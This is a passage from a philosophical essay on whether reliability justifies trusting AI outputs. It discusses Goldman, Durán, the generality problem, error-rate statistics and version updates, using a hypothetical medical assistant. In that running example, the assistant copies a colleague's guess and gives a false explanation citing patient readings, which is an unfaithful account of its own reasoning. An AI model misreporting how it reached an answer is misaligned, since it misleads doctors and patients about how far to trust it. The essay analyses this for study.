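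Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. Goldman's central principle is therefore that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he needed a further principle for inference because even good reasoning can give bad results from bad premises. An inferred belief is justified if its premises are justified and the method is *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it mostly leads from true beliefs to true beliefs. An AI system similarly depends on its inputs, so an assistant that reads medical records well will still give wrong diagnoses in a hospital that keeps them badly.

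Goldman didn't assume that a person with a justified belief could state a justification for it, or even had one. This makes his theory attractive for systems whose workings nobody can follow. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied it to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Under their *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if her belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine, where a good cup makes the next one more likely to be good only if the machine is reliable and the first cup wasn't just luck.

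If nobody can follow a simulation's steps, the evidence that it is reliable has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek list four sources. The first is *verification and validation*, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world. The second is *robustness analysis*, which tests whether different models give the same result. The third is the past successes and failures of the methods used. The fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

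One example of robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result, is a comparison of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other modelled travel between small areas of population. When such different models agree, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of either. But the researchers gave both models the same starting conditions, so agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions. Similarly, if two language models learned from much the same text, their agreement can't reveal a mistake that both picked up from it.

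### Two definitions of a justified belief

Durán later extended the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and compared it with a rival based on transparency. He defines justified belief in an output in two ways:

- **By transparency:** a person is justified in believing an output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and she has reasons to believe that this was the path.
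- **By reliability:** a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Such a system produces true outputs most of the time, and people must have designed, built and maintained it in line with a range of reliability indicators.

The transparency definition is too weak as it stands. Suppose the embolism assistant had written that it was copying a colleague's guess, and an engineer had confirmed this. The doctor would know how the assistant reached its answer and have reason to believe that account, but the method might still be poor. Defenders of transparency would presumably add that the method must be a good way of reaching true answers. They would then need a way to tell good methods from bad ones, and for an unfamiliar kind of algorithm, that might well be its track record.

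The reliability definition has a different gap, because it places no condition on why the person believes the output. A doctor who accepts a reliable assistant's diagnosis only because it matches her horoscope would count as justified. Goldman's own theory avoids this result because it makes justification depend on the whole process that led to her belief.

### Three types of reliability indicator

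Durán sorts the evidence for reliability into three types. *Technical performance* covers how well people have built, tested and maintained the algorithm. For example, if a program predicts how a disease will progress, researchers can compare its predictions with the outcomes of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. This kind of evidence can also count against a system. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses after its makers had not tested its software thoroughly. Its error messages were often cryptic, and it had no safeguard against software failures.

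*Computer-based scientific practice* covers how far the algorithm draws on established science. BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, used known relations among diseases, genes and drugs to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán imagines a second system that suggests a drug from patterns in data, with none of this knowledge built in. He thinks researchers shouldn't believe its suggestion at first, but could once they had fitted it into what they knew about COVID-19 and clinical trials had supported it.

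Durán calls the remaining type the *social construction of reliability*, meaning the debates and further tests through which people accept or reject an algorithm's outputs. The name is a little misleading, because debate can't make a false output true. After the baricitinib suggestion, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. The team behind the suggestion largely accepted this. The debate had exposed a limit that the system's users had not stated.

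Durán gives no rule for weighing the indicators against each other and expects their importance to vary with context. Two careful people could therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether to call it reliable.

### The network that claimed to recognise criminals

Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Durán says it was right about 95% of the time.

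Wu and Zhang's figure of 0.954 is the *area under the curve*, the chance that the network gives a higher "criminal" score to a random photograph from the criminal group than to a random one from the other group. The share of photographs it classifies correctly could be lower, and depends on the score above which it labels a photograph "criminal".

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels assigned at random. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so with the real labels it had found some genuine difference between the two sets of photographs. But this check couldn't show what the difference was. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, mention models that learned to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images. Wu and Zhang's network could similarly have used any accidental difference in how people had taken or collected the photographs,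 though they did try to rule out effects of lighting, angle and clothing.

Durán argues that researchers who used a neural network to identify criminals from facial features had no justification for believing that anyone it identified was a criminal, "regardless of how accurate their algorithm is". He argues that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. He also objects that the network had no connection with what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know about crime.

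A pure reliabilist can say that 95% accuracy on one set of photographs is poor evidence of how often the network would be right elsewhere. The comparison with Ptolemy helps her less. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's system to predict where Mars would appear was relying on a method that worked, so she should say that his belief about where Mars would appear was justified. That justification does not extend to his belief that Mars went round the Earth.

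The point about criminology helps her if it shows that the outputs are often false, which it may, depending on what "criminal" means. The labels are accurate if it means "convicted or wanted", but they are a poor guide if it means "likely to commit crimes", since courts convict some innocent people and the police never catch many offenders. In that second sense, a network could match the labels 95% of the time and be right about people much less often.

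A reliabilist can also object that most people are not criminals. In Wu and Zhang's collection, about 40% of the photographs came from the criminal group. Suppose the network classifies 95% of each group correctly, and a town uses it on 10,000 residents, of whom 100 have convictions. It will flag 95 of those 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or 16%, will have a conviction. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, yet someone who believes each "criminal" verdict will be wrong about five times in six. (Belief in its "non-criminal" verdicts would almost always be true.)

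But suppose these problems were absent, and that wherever anyone tested the network, 95% of the people it called criminals really had committed crimes. A pure reliabilist would have to say that a belief based on its output was justified, even if the network had no connection with criminology. Durán apparently would disagree, and his definition allows him to, because it requires a reliable system to have the right sort of history. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) adds that "accuracy" should include the soundness of the procedures as well as the match between predictions and outcomes. That is a possible view, but it means that justification no longer depends only on how often the outputs are true.

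It seems better to treat a missing connection with established science as evidence. It gives people a good reason to doubt that the accuracy is real or will last, and a long enough record under varied conditions could in principle outweigh it. (Whether the police may treat people as suspects on such a basis is a moral question that no record of accuracy can settle.)

### Norman, Truetemp and the need for reasons

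Internalists object that even real reliability isn't enough. BonJour's clairvoyant Norman is one of their examples, and Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is a similar one. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Truetemp's head that senses the temperature and makes him think of it. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right, as he always is about temperatures. He doesn't know why these thoughts come to him and has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature. Someone who believes everything a chatbot tells her, and has never wondered whether it is usually right, is in much the same position.

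BonJour objects that such people believe irresponsibly. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo replies that this argument relies on a very questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

Other reliabilists try to explain why Norman's belief seems unjustified. In one theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and judge a belief by which list its source is on. Clairvoyance resembles the processes on the unreliable list, so people judge Norman's belief to be unjustified even when a philosopher tells them that his clairvoyance is reliable. This theory explains the judgement but does not show that it is correct.

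Another reply is that Norman and Truetemp have a defeater. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several other reliabilist answers and proposes a version of this one based on higher-order defeat, in which a belief loses justification because of doubts about how it was formed. Goldman had added a condition to his theory that could have a similar effect. Under this condition, a belief from a reliable process is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. If Norman had considered how likely he was to be clairvoyant, he might have dropped his belief about the President. Similarly, a doctor could lose her justification by ignoring a published trial that would have changed her mind about the assistant.

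Many users of AI have a reason for trust that Norman lacks. A doctor, for example, may have read a study in which the assistant did well. Norman could get similar evidence by writing down his hunches about the President and comparing them with the news.

Durán and Formanek make this reply part of their theory. In its first step, a person can gain a justified belief by relying on a reliable simulation, without justifying the method. But if a researcher claims that some way of testing the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons. This second step rests on what philosophers call the *JJ-principle*, the principle that a method can yield justified beliefs only if the method is justified too. Durán and Formanek say that ordinary process reliabilism, which rejects the principle, can't explain why scientists put so much effort into verification and validation. This seems unfair to Goldman,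 who could say that scientists want to use reliable methods and that testing is a reliable way to identify them.

The internalist can answer that anyone who adds the JJ-principle to an externalist theory has conceded her point. Schmidt and Blatt agree that the resulting theory is no longer purely externalist, and they call it a hybrid because it requires both that the process be reliable and that someone have reasons to think so. Durán still calls his later version externalist, but he means that the evidence is external to the algorithm, whereas epistemologists usually mean external to the believer's mind. A validation study that the doctor has read is outside the algorithm but within her own perspective, so an internalist can count it among the doctor's reasons.

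The hybrid also faces the old problem of regress. If the doctor needs reasons to trust the assistant, she may need reasons to trust the study, and then reasons to trust those reasons. Durán and Formanek accept that their theory requires a chain of reliable processes, and say they can't answer where it ends. Grote and colleagues point out that a record of proper use and the trust of experts are good evidence only where a field already has sound standards for using such systems. Judges, for instance, still disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. In fields without such standards, computational reliabilism may presuppose the guidance it was meant to provide.

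For someone deciding whether to trust an AI system, the hybrid is still more useful than the pure theory. Goldman said he was describing people's ordinary standards for justified belief, not giving advice. A doctor can't choose the reliable assistant over the unreliable one unless she can find out something that distinguishes them. She needs better evidence than Norman has, which test results can supply, but she doesn't need an endless chain of reasons. Beddor considers combining reliabilism with *evidentialism*, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence, a promising way to avoid reliabilism's known problems in general.

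### The person, the system and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt argue that the person and the system must be reliable as a pair. Suppose an assistant gives 100 diagnoses, of which 90 are right. A doctor who accepts all of them will be right 90% of the time. Another doctor knows which kinds of patient the assistant handles badly and sets aside 12 diagnoses, 7 of which are wrong. She accepts the other 88, of which 85, or about 97%, are right. A user can also make things worse by ignoring good answers or reading too much into them.

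Durán gives the example of a model that predicted the risk from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care that patients with different histories had received. Doctors assumed that the ratings compared patients who had all received the same care. A doctor who made that assumption might wrongly conclude from the accurate rating that a patient with asthma could safely go home.

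Schmidt and Blatt's own example is KIARA, a project to develop a robot that helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot can map radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. A police officer who doesn't know this could assume that an area is safe because it looks clear on the map. The robot also labels the objects it detects and gives each label a confidence score, such as "door, 100%". A new user may take that as proof of a door, whereas someone who knows the system will be more cautious.

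They argue that how often the person and the system must be right depends on what is at stake. In a well-known pair of cases they use, a man sees a long queue at his bank on Friday and goes home, because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be a disaster, many people would say he doesn't know until he has checked the opening hours, even though his evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge *pragmatic encroachment*. Its opponents, the purists, say the stakes change only what he should do.

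For the doctor, much of the dispute makes no practical difference, since both sides can accept a standard rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that the patient has a clot, B the benefit of treating someone who has one, and C the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a clot is above 20%. If the harm is four times the benefit, as it might be for a patient who bleeds easily, the probability has to be above 80%. The rule also shows why one overall accuracy figure is not enough. The doctor needs to know how often the assistant reports a clot that isn't there and how often it misses one that is, because these errors do different kinds of harm.

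Paul Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, argued that a single terrible mistake can be enough to stop people from regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if such mistakes are too rare to affect the statistics. One example is a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect but then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán replies that this may demand more certainty than any theory can offer. He seems right that one error doesn't show that a system's error rate is high. But even a low rate, such as one in 1,000, may be unacceptable where mistakes can send people to prison.

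### What a run of correct answers shows

Suppose testers give a system 300 independent cases and it gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be even smaller. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

If a system has made no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single mistake in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. By the same standard, the doctor's assistant, with 97 correct diagnoses out of 100, could have a true error rate as high as 7% or 8%. For uses where errors must be extremely rare, collecting enough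 cases may be impractical.

"95% confidence" that the error rate is below 1% means that the testers' method will seldom mislead them. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to expect before the test. Grote and colleagues explain that this kind of statistical guarantee holds only before the testers draw their sample, because the sample they get may happen to be unrepresentative.

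The cases also have to be independent. If the 300 questions cover only 30 patients, with ten questions each, and an assistant that misunderstands a patient tends to get all ten wrong, the test may be worth little more than 30 independent cases. Thirty cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 10%. The testers must also mark the answers correctly, which requires a correct answer key.

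A test score tends to overstate a system's accuracy when developers used the same test to choose that system. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a test of 300 questions. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will typically score about 93% by luck alone. Grote and colleagues therefore say that developers should keep the test data separate and use it only once, after they have chosen a system. A published benchmark that developers have used repeatedly to compare versions gives a weaker guarantee than its number of questions suggests.

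A high score can also hide inconsistency. Two models could both score 97% when they try each question once. One might always get the same 3% of questions wrong, and it would still score 97% if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. The other might have a 3% chance of error on every question, and it would get all five tries right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A hospital assistant like the second model may get a case right once and wrong the next time.

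For someone who asks a question once, the single-try rate is still the relevant one. Asking again may expose scattered errors, but not an error that the assistant makes every time. If the assistant answers "embolism" on one run and "pneumonia" on the next, the doctor knows that at least one answer is wrong.

Durán says that if an algorithm makes the same serious error in two or more independent runs under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic rather than bad luck. But an error that doesn't recur may also be a lasting feature of the system. A model that makes a dangerous mistake on one try in 50 has a 98% chance of avoiding it on the next try, yet over thousands of patients it will make the mistake many times.

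### What a certificate would have to contain

Few doctors, and fewer patients, can run these tests themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that most people need *certifiers*, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards and whose assessments others can reasonably trust. They add that this trust makes sense only where experts and the public are free to examine the certifiers and expose misconduct.

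A certifier would need more than the system's test scores. Schmidt and Blatt say that developers should supply a *construction model*, which describes the system's main parts, how they work together, the important design choices, the problems the developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. The European Union's AI Act already requires technical documentation for general-purpose AI systems. Such documentation is much less than a full explanation of each answer, but the need for it means that computational reliabilism can't avoid transparency altogether. In the embolism case, a certifier who knew that the assistant read colleagues' notes could test it on records with and without a guess in them, which might not occur to a certifier who had seen only its score.

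The certificate also has to cover the people who will use the system. For the KIARA robot, Schmidt and Blatt want certified training, so that officers learn what the radiation map can't detect. For medical systems, they suggest something like a clinical trial. A hospital could randomly assign some doctors to work with the assistant and others without it, then compare how often each group was right. This would measure how reliable doctor and assistant are together. Grote and colleagues warn that such trials raise methodological problems that drug trials don't, which may make the results less trustworthy.

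To be useful to the doctor, the certificate would have to state the number of independent cases, the rate of each kind of error, and whether the developers had seen the test beforehand. It would also have to identify the version tested, since an update could change the error rate. Schmidt and Blatt add that the rates for particular social groups matter as well as the overall rate. The certificate should also state which patients the cases came from, because an assistant that does well with patients in general can still do badly with patients like the doctor's.

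## Choosing the cases over which reliability is measured

The AI assistant's track record depends on which earlier cases the doctor counts. Suppose it has answered 10,000 medical questions and got 95% of them right. In 1,000 of these cases it diagnosed a rare condition (assume for now that embolism is rare), and only 70% of those diagnoses were right. All 1,000 records included a colleague's guess. The assistant was right 90% of the time when that guess was correct, but only 40% of the time when it named the wrong condition.

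Its latest diagnosis of embolism belongs to several of these groups. A process reliabilist who counts all medical questions will say that the doctor's belief comes from a very reliable process. One who counts only rare conditions will say that the process is less reliable. If the guess is misleading, one who counts only records with misleading guesses will say that the process is wrong more often than right. The doctor can't tell whether the 40% or the 90% applies to her patient without finding out whether he has a clot.

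These rates are invented, but misleading guesses do have this kind of effect. *ROUNDS* (2026) gave seven models all the clinical evidence in a case, then advice that named a wrong diagnosis. On one dataset, their final answers were right 61.0% of the time on average when the advice came from a layperson and 34.1% when the same advice came from a clinician.

### The generality problem

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilism has no principled way to choose which success rate determines whether a belief is justified. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. What happened in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a *process type*, a general kind of process, has one. But her belief came from several types of process with different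 success rates, including seeing, judging a tree by its leaves, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since she was looking through glass. People who classify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong.

Smith's belief is plainly justified, so a reliabilist will want to pick one of the reliable types. But if he picks the type to fit a verdict he has already reached, his theory explains nothing. Conee and Feldman compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding what counts as suitable by looking at the winners. They require a general rule for choosing types whose success rates match how justified people's beliefs are. They also don't allow the reliabilist to borrow from a rival theory, for example by recognising only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

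Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not in believing that it has a certain number of leaves. Scientific categories don't single out one type either, because the same event in Smith's brain is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process.

Another idea is to make the type as narrow as possible, so that it covers only beliefs with exactly the same causes. Suppose that only elm leaves have a certain number of tiny notches. Smith knows what elms look like and recognises one by its notches. Jones counts the notches, divides by his "tree number", six, and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. Each of their narrowest types is perfectly reliable, because only an elm would have set it off, even though Jones's method is nonsense.

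Lyons proposes a more promising rule in *Algorithm and Parameters*. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same step-by-step procedure produced them, with the same values for psychological factors that affect how it runs, such as attention or drunkenness. For example, multiplying two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by adding repeatedly and by the method taught in school are three different types of process.

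### A statistical rule that collapses

James Beebe proposed using statistics to choose the type. His rule starts with a broad type whose members solve the same problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. If some factor changes the success rate, the rule splits the type by that factor. The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the belief and that no factor can split further. For vision, the rule should separate bright scenes from dim ones because lighting affects the success rate, but it should not separate scenes by day of the week, which has no effect.

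Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the rule fails. Suppose it selects the type T for some true belief. Let T⁺ be the members of T that produced true beliefs, so that

P(true | T⁺) = 1

If the belief is true, P(true | T) must be 1. Otherwise, belonging to T⁺, the cases in T that produce true beliefs, would change the success rate, and the rule should have split T further. By the same argument, P(true | T) must be 0 if the belief is false. Either the rule selects no type at all, or it counts every true belief as reliably formed and every false belief as unreliably formed, in which case a lucky guess would be justified.

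It doesn't help to ignore small differences in the success rate, or differences that don't cross the threshold for reliability, because splitting the true beliefs from the false ones will still make a large enough difference. A better repair is to forbid splits that refer to the outcome, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon did in the work on probability that Beebe adapted. Dutant and Olsson reply that other factors can have much the same effect. If Smith calls every tree with fairly big leaves a maple, she will be right much more often near maples. Counting only the cases near maples makes her bad method look reliable, and the rule allows it because "near maples" doesn't mention whether her belief is true.

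The hospital's records could have the same problem. Suppose the assistant copied the guess in half of the 1,000 rare cases and weighed the medical evidence in the other half:

| How the assistant reached its answer | Right when the guess was correct | Right when the guess was misleading | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the guess | 300 of 300 | 0 of 200 | 60% |
| Weighed the evidence | 240 of 300 | 160 of 200 | 80% |
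| Both together | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Splitting the copied answers by whether the guess was correct gives success rates of 100% and 0%. Reliability is then the same as truth, even though neither copying nor the correctness of the guess is defined by whether the assistant's answer was right.

Dutant and Olsson also consider allowing only *natural kinds*, the categories that appear in scientific laws. But different sciences divide the same events differently, and there may be no single broadest type left. *A new statistical solution to the generality problem* (2018) accepts their refutation of Beebe and proposes another statistical rule, which also faces serious objections.

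Some philosophers reply that everyone has this problem. Anyone who infers that a source's latest answer is probably right because the source is usually right has to decide which of its earlier answers to count. An internalist doctor who relies on the assistant's record has to choose among the same rates. This reply is fair for practical purposes, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to reliabilism. The internalist can say that the doctor should use whatever she knows about the case, whereas a theory that defines justification by reliability requires some fact about which type is relevant. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends reliabilists who answer the objection without first giving a theory of which type is relevant.

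### Buijsman's local range

Even after choosing a process type, a reliabilist has to decide which uses of it count. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) uses AI systems to argue that reliability should be measured over a local range. He thinks people can sometimes gain justified beliefs just by accepting a well-tested system's outputs. But almost every such system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. One image classifier recognised vehicles in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplow. If people who use such a system in ordinary conditions can still have justified beliefs, the strange inputs can't all count against its reliability.

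One objection is that the process type should be narrower, such as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles". Buijsman answers that existing accounts of process types don't allow this. If the type depends on the user's evidence, that evidence is always just the system's output. If it depends on how people ordinarily describe the process, they will say that the user believed the computer. According to Buijsman, Lyons's rule also gives one broad type, because the system runs the same program each time and the user does the same thing. Beebe's rule gives narrower types, but it fails.

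His claim about Lyons's rule is doubtful for a language model. The same network produces every answer, but it may use different methods on different questions, as the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest. If copying a guess and weighing evidence are different step-by-step procedures, Lyons's rule would put them in different types. Lyons wrote about human minds, though, so applying the rule to a language model would extend Lyons's theory.

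Buijsman also rejects the proposal that only "normal" circumstances count. These can't just be circumstances like those in the training data, because the data may leave out ordinary cases, such as stop signs with tape on them. They can't just be whatever circumstances the designers intended either, because designers may hope for too much or be surprised by what a system can do. The everyday meaning of "normal" fails too. Some programs that classified faces by gender were right about 99% of the time for white men but as little as 65.3% of the time for another group. All these faces are normal in the everyday sense, so a single average would hide this difference.

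The example of the faces supports his view better than the overturned bus does. Conee and Feldman use William Alston's definition of reliability, which counts only the sorts of situation people typically encounter and so already excludes most overturned buses. Durán also follows Alston in requiring good results over "an appropriate range of cases". Both standards leave open whether to average over all the faces.

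Buijsman suggests limiting the range to cases that have similar *content* and whose inputs differ from the actual one only in small, plausible ways. For the embolism diagnosis, cases with similar content are those where the assistant said "embolism" or should have. The system's success must not be an accident, and nobody may choose the range because the system does well there. Otherwise, adding would count as a reliable way to multiply when the range includes only 2 and 2, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2.

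He leaves open what makes success non-accidental, how wide the range of cases should be, and whether worse errors should count for more. Measuring how similar cases are may also bring back the generality problem. Two patients' records can agree on heart rate, oxygen and age, and differ only in whether a colleague has written down a guess. A doctor might think the records almost identical, but if an assistant copies guesses, that difference determines how it answers.

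### Which period counts

Measured reliability also depends on the period the record covers. Suppose the assistant answered 1,000 questions before an update and got 96% right, then answered 100 after it and got 80% right. Its success rate is about 94.5% over the whole period, but 80% since the update. Both figures could describe the same process type, such as diagnosing rare conditions, so choosing a process type doesn't settle which figure to use.

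Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, considers five answers. A process might count as reliable if its record is good at every point from its first use on, by some special date, during some fixed period, up to now, or around now. He argues that none works.

One of his objections is that reliabilists could learn about history without investigating it. Guesses are unjustified, so if reliabilism is true, guessing must have been unreliable over whatever period is used to measure reliability. But our distant ancestors may have guessed constantly and well, using cues they had picked up unconsciously, and nobody can rule that out just by thinking about justification.

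His other objections concern processes close to the threshold for reliability. A single true or false belief could determine whether all the beliefs such a process produces are justified. If its record kept crossing the threshold, beliefs would keep gaining and losing justification without the people who held them noticing any change. These objections have less force if justification comes in degrees, as Lyons assumes. One more error in 1,000 cases would then make a belief very slightly less justified.

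*Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* replies that there are reasonable periods over which to measure reliability, and that Frise's argument either needs premises he hasn't supported or repeats older disputes about reliabilism. For an AI system, the recent record seems most useful. Because a system can change overnight, a hospital would do better to start a new record with each version than to count back a fixed number of months.

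### Updates, new wording and hostile inputs

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that marked essays. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the score rose by about 0.03 to 0.06 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. A good record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Users may not know that the version has changed, because the company that hosts a model can change it while keeping the same name.

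A new version of a system can have a higher average score and still answer some questions worse. If the old version gets 95 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 96, the new version may have lost three correct answers and gained four. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found many such losses when newer models replaced older ones in judging search results. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal reliably identifies which answers will get worse.

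*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set of different ones. It measures the change between version t and version t + 1 as

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

where x is a request and g is the kind of action the system takes, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. D shows how many cases need another look, but it would miss a change from "embolism" to "pneumonia", since both are answers. The hospital would also have to mark the diagnoses themselves.

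Changing the wording of a case can affect accuracy as much as changing the model. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 11 models on the same clinical facts written in a clinician's voice and in patients' voices, and all 11 were less accurate on the patients' versions. In one case, 8 of the 11 diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinician's version, while 8 diagnosed Lewy body dementia from a version in another voice. An assistant with an excellent record on doctors' notes may therefore do worse when patients describe their own symptoms.

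Someone may also choose inputs to cause errors. Small changes to a picture of a yellow bus have made a classifier label it an ostrich. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added weak or strong misleading evidence to 318 medical cases, and the strong evidence lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak. Buijsman would count altered inputs when measuring reliability if the changes are plausible, but how plausible they are depends on who can edit the record and what they stand to gain. Someone who finds an edit that works can use it every time, so the assistant's success rate on unaltered records is a poor guide to its success rate on records that person has edited.

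Engineers handle some of these problems by fixing the range in advance. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Fixing the range in advance stops a company from choosing it after seeing the results, but doesn't establish which range determines whether a belief is justified.

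### Explanations as evidence of the process type

In the hospital's records, answers were right 60% of the time when the assistant copied the guess and 80% when it weighed the evidence. The doctor can't see which it did for her patient. Without an explanation, she has only the average for rare conditions, 70%. With a faithful one, she can lower her estimate to 60% if the assistant copied the guess or raise it to 80% if it weighed the evidence. Faithfulness matters to a reliabilist because a faithful explanation is evidence about which process type produced the answer.

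The assistant's false explanation makes her use the wrong rate. Because it cites the heart rate and the oxygen level, she thinks the answer came from a process that is right 80% of the time, when it came from one that is right 60% of the time. An incomplete explanation can also mislead her. If the assistant needed both the readings and the guess but mentioned only the readings, she would group its answer with those based on the readings alone.

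How far an explanation narrows the type depends on how often the assistant would have given it anyway. Suppose it cites the readings in all 500 cases where it weighed the evidence, and also in 400 of the 500 where it copied. If 60% of those 400 copied answers are right, as is usual when it copies, then 640 of the 900 answers that come with this explanation are right. That is about 71%, compared with 70% of all 1,000 answers, so the explanation gives the doctor almost no extra reason to trust the answer.

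A hospital could measure that 71% without knowing whether any of the explanations were faithful. "Accepting answers whose explanations cite the readings" is a process type with its own success rate. For some systems, answers with good explanations might be correct much more often. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between scores for the quality of clinical reasoning and diagnostic accuracy. That correlation is moderate, and it needn't hold across a single system's answers.

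### Other ways to narrow the type

The doctor may not need an explanation to find out that a guess was involved. A log of the assistant's inputs would show that the record contained one, and rerunning the case without it would show whether the answer depended on it. But if the assistant reads only a summary, a log of its inputs won't show that an idea began as someone's guess, so the log has to go back to the original notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers inserted diagnoses into notes, and a clinician judged that the record didn't support 14 of those checked. Seven of the 14 reappeared in summaries that an AI system wrote from the notes.

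Repeated sampling can help too. The hospital could run each past case ten times and work out how often the assistant was right when all ten answers agreed. But an assistant that always copies the guess would also give the same answer all ten times.

A probe on the model's activations might detect copying, if the hospital had access to the activations and enough cases where it knew whether the assistant had copied. The probe wouldn't have to detect copying perfectly. If the answers it flags are right 62% of the time and the others 78%, the doctor can use those rates even if nobody knows exactly what the probe responds to.

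Knowledge of the subject can also narrow the cases over which reliability is measured. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) describes how scientists interpret these scores using what they know about protein regions that have no fixed shape. They can tell which parts of a prediction to trust even without an explanation of how AlphaFold made it. People without such knowledge may be unable to use a system's outputs reliably.

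Narrowing the group leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a success rate. A hospital with 1,000 rare diagnoses may have only 30 that share this patient's age, symptoms and kind of note, which is too few to show much about the error rate. A sensible policy is to narrow the group by features that people can know before they learn whether the answer is right, and to stop when too few cases remain. This policy only helps the doctor choose which rate to use. It wouldn't satisfy Conee and Feldman, because the number of cases a hospital happens to have can't determine whether a belief is justified.

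## How far an unfaithful explanation should lower confidence in the answer

Suppose an engineer reruns the embolism case without the colleague's guess, and the assistant answers "pneumonia". The doctor now knows that the guess produced the original diagnosis and that the explanation was false. She hasn't yet given the drugs, and must decide how much, if at all, to lower her confidence in the diagnosis.

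### Rebutting and undercutting

A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the belief is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the evidence for the belief supports it. For example, if an object looks red, that is normally a good reason to believe it is red. Suppose someone then learns that the object is lit by red lights, which can make things of other colors look red. This gives her no reason to think the object isn't red, but she can no longer tell whether it is from how it looks.

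A scan showing no clot would rebut the diagnosis, while learning that the explanation was false undercuts it. This is because the doctor has learned something about how the assistant reached its answer but nothing new about the patient's lungs.

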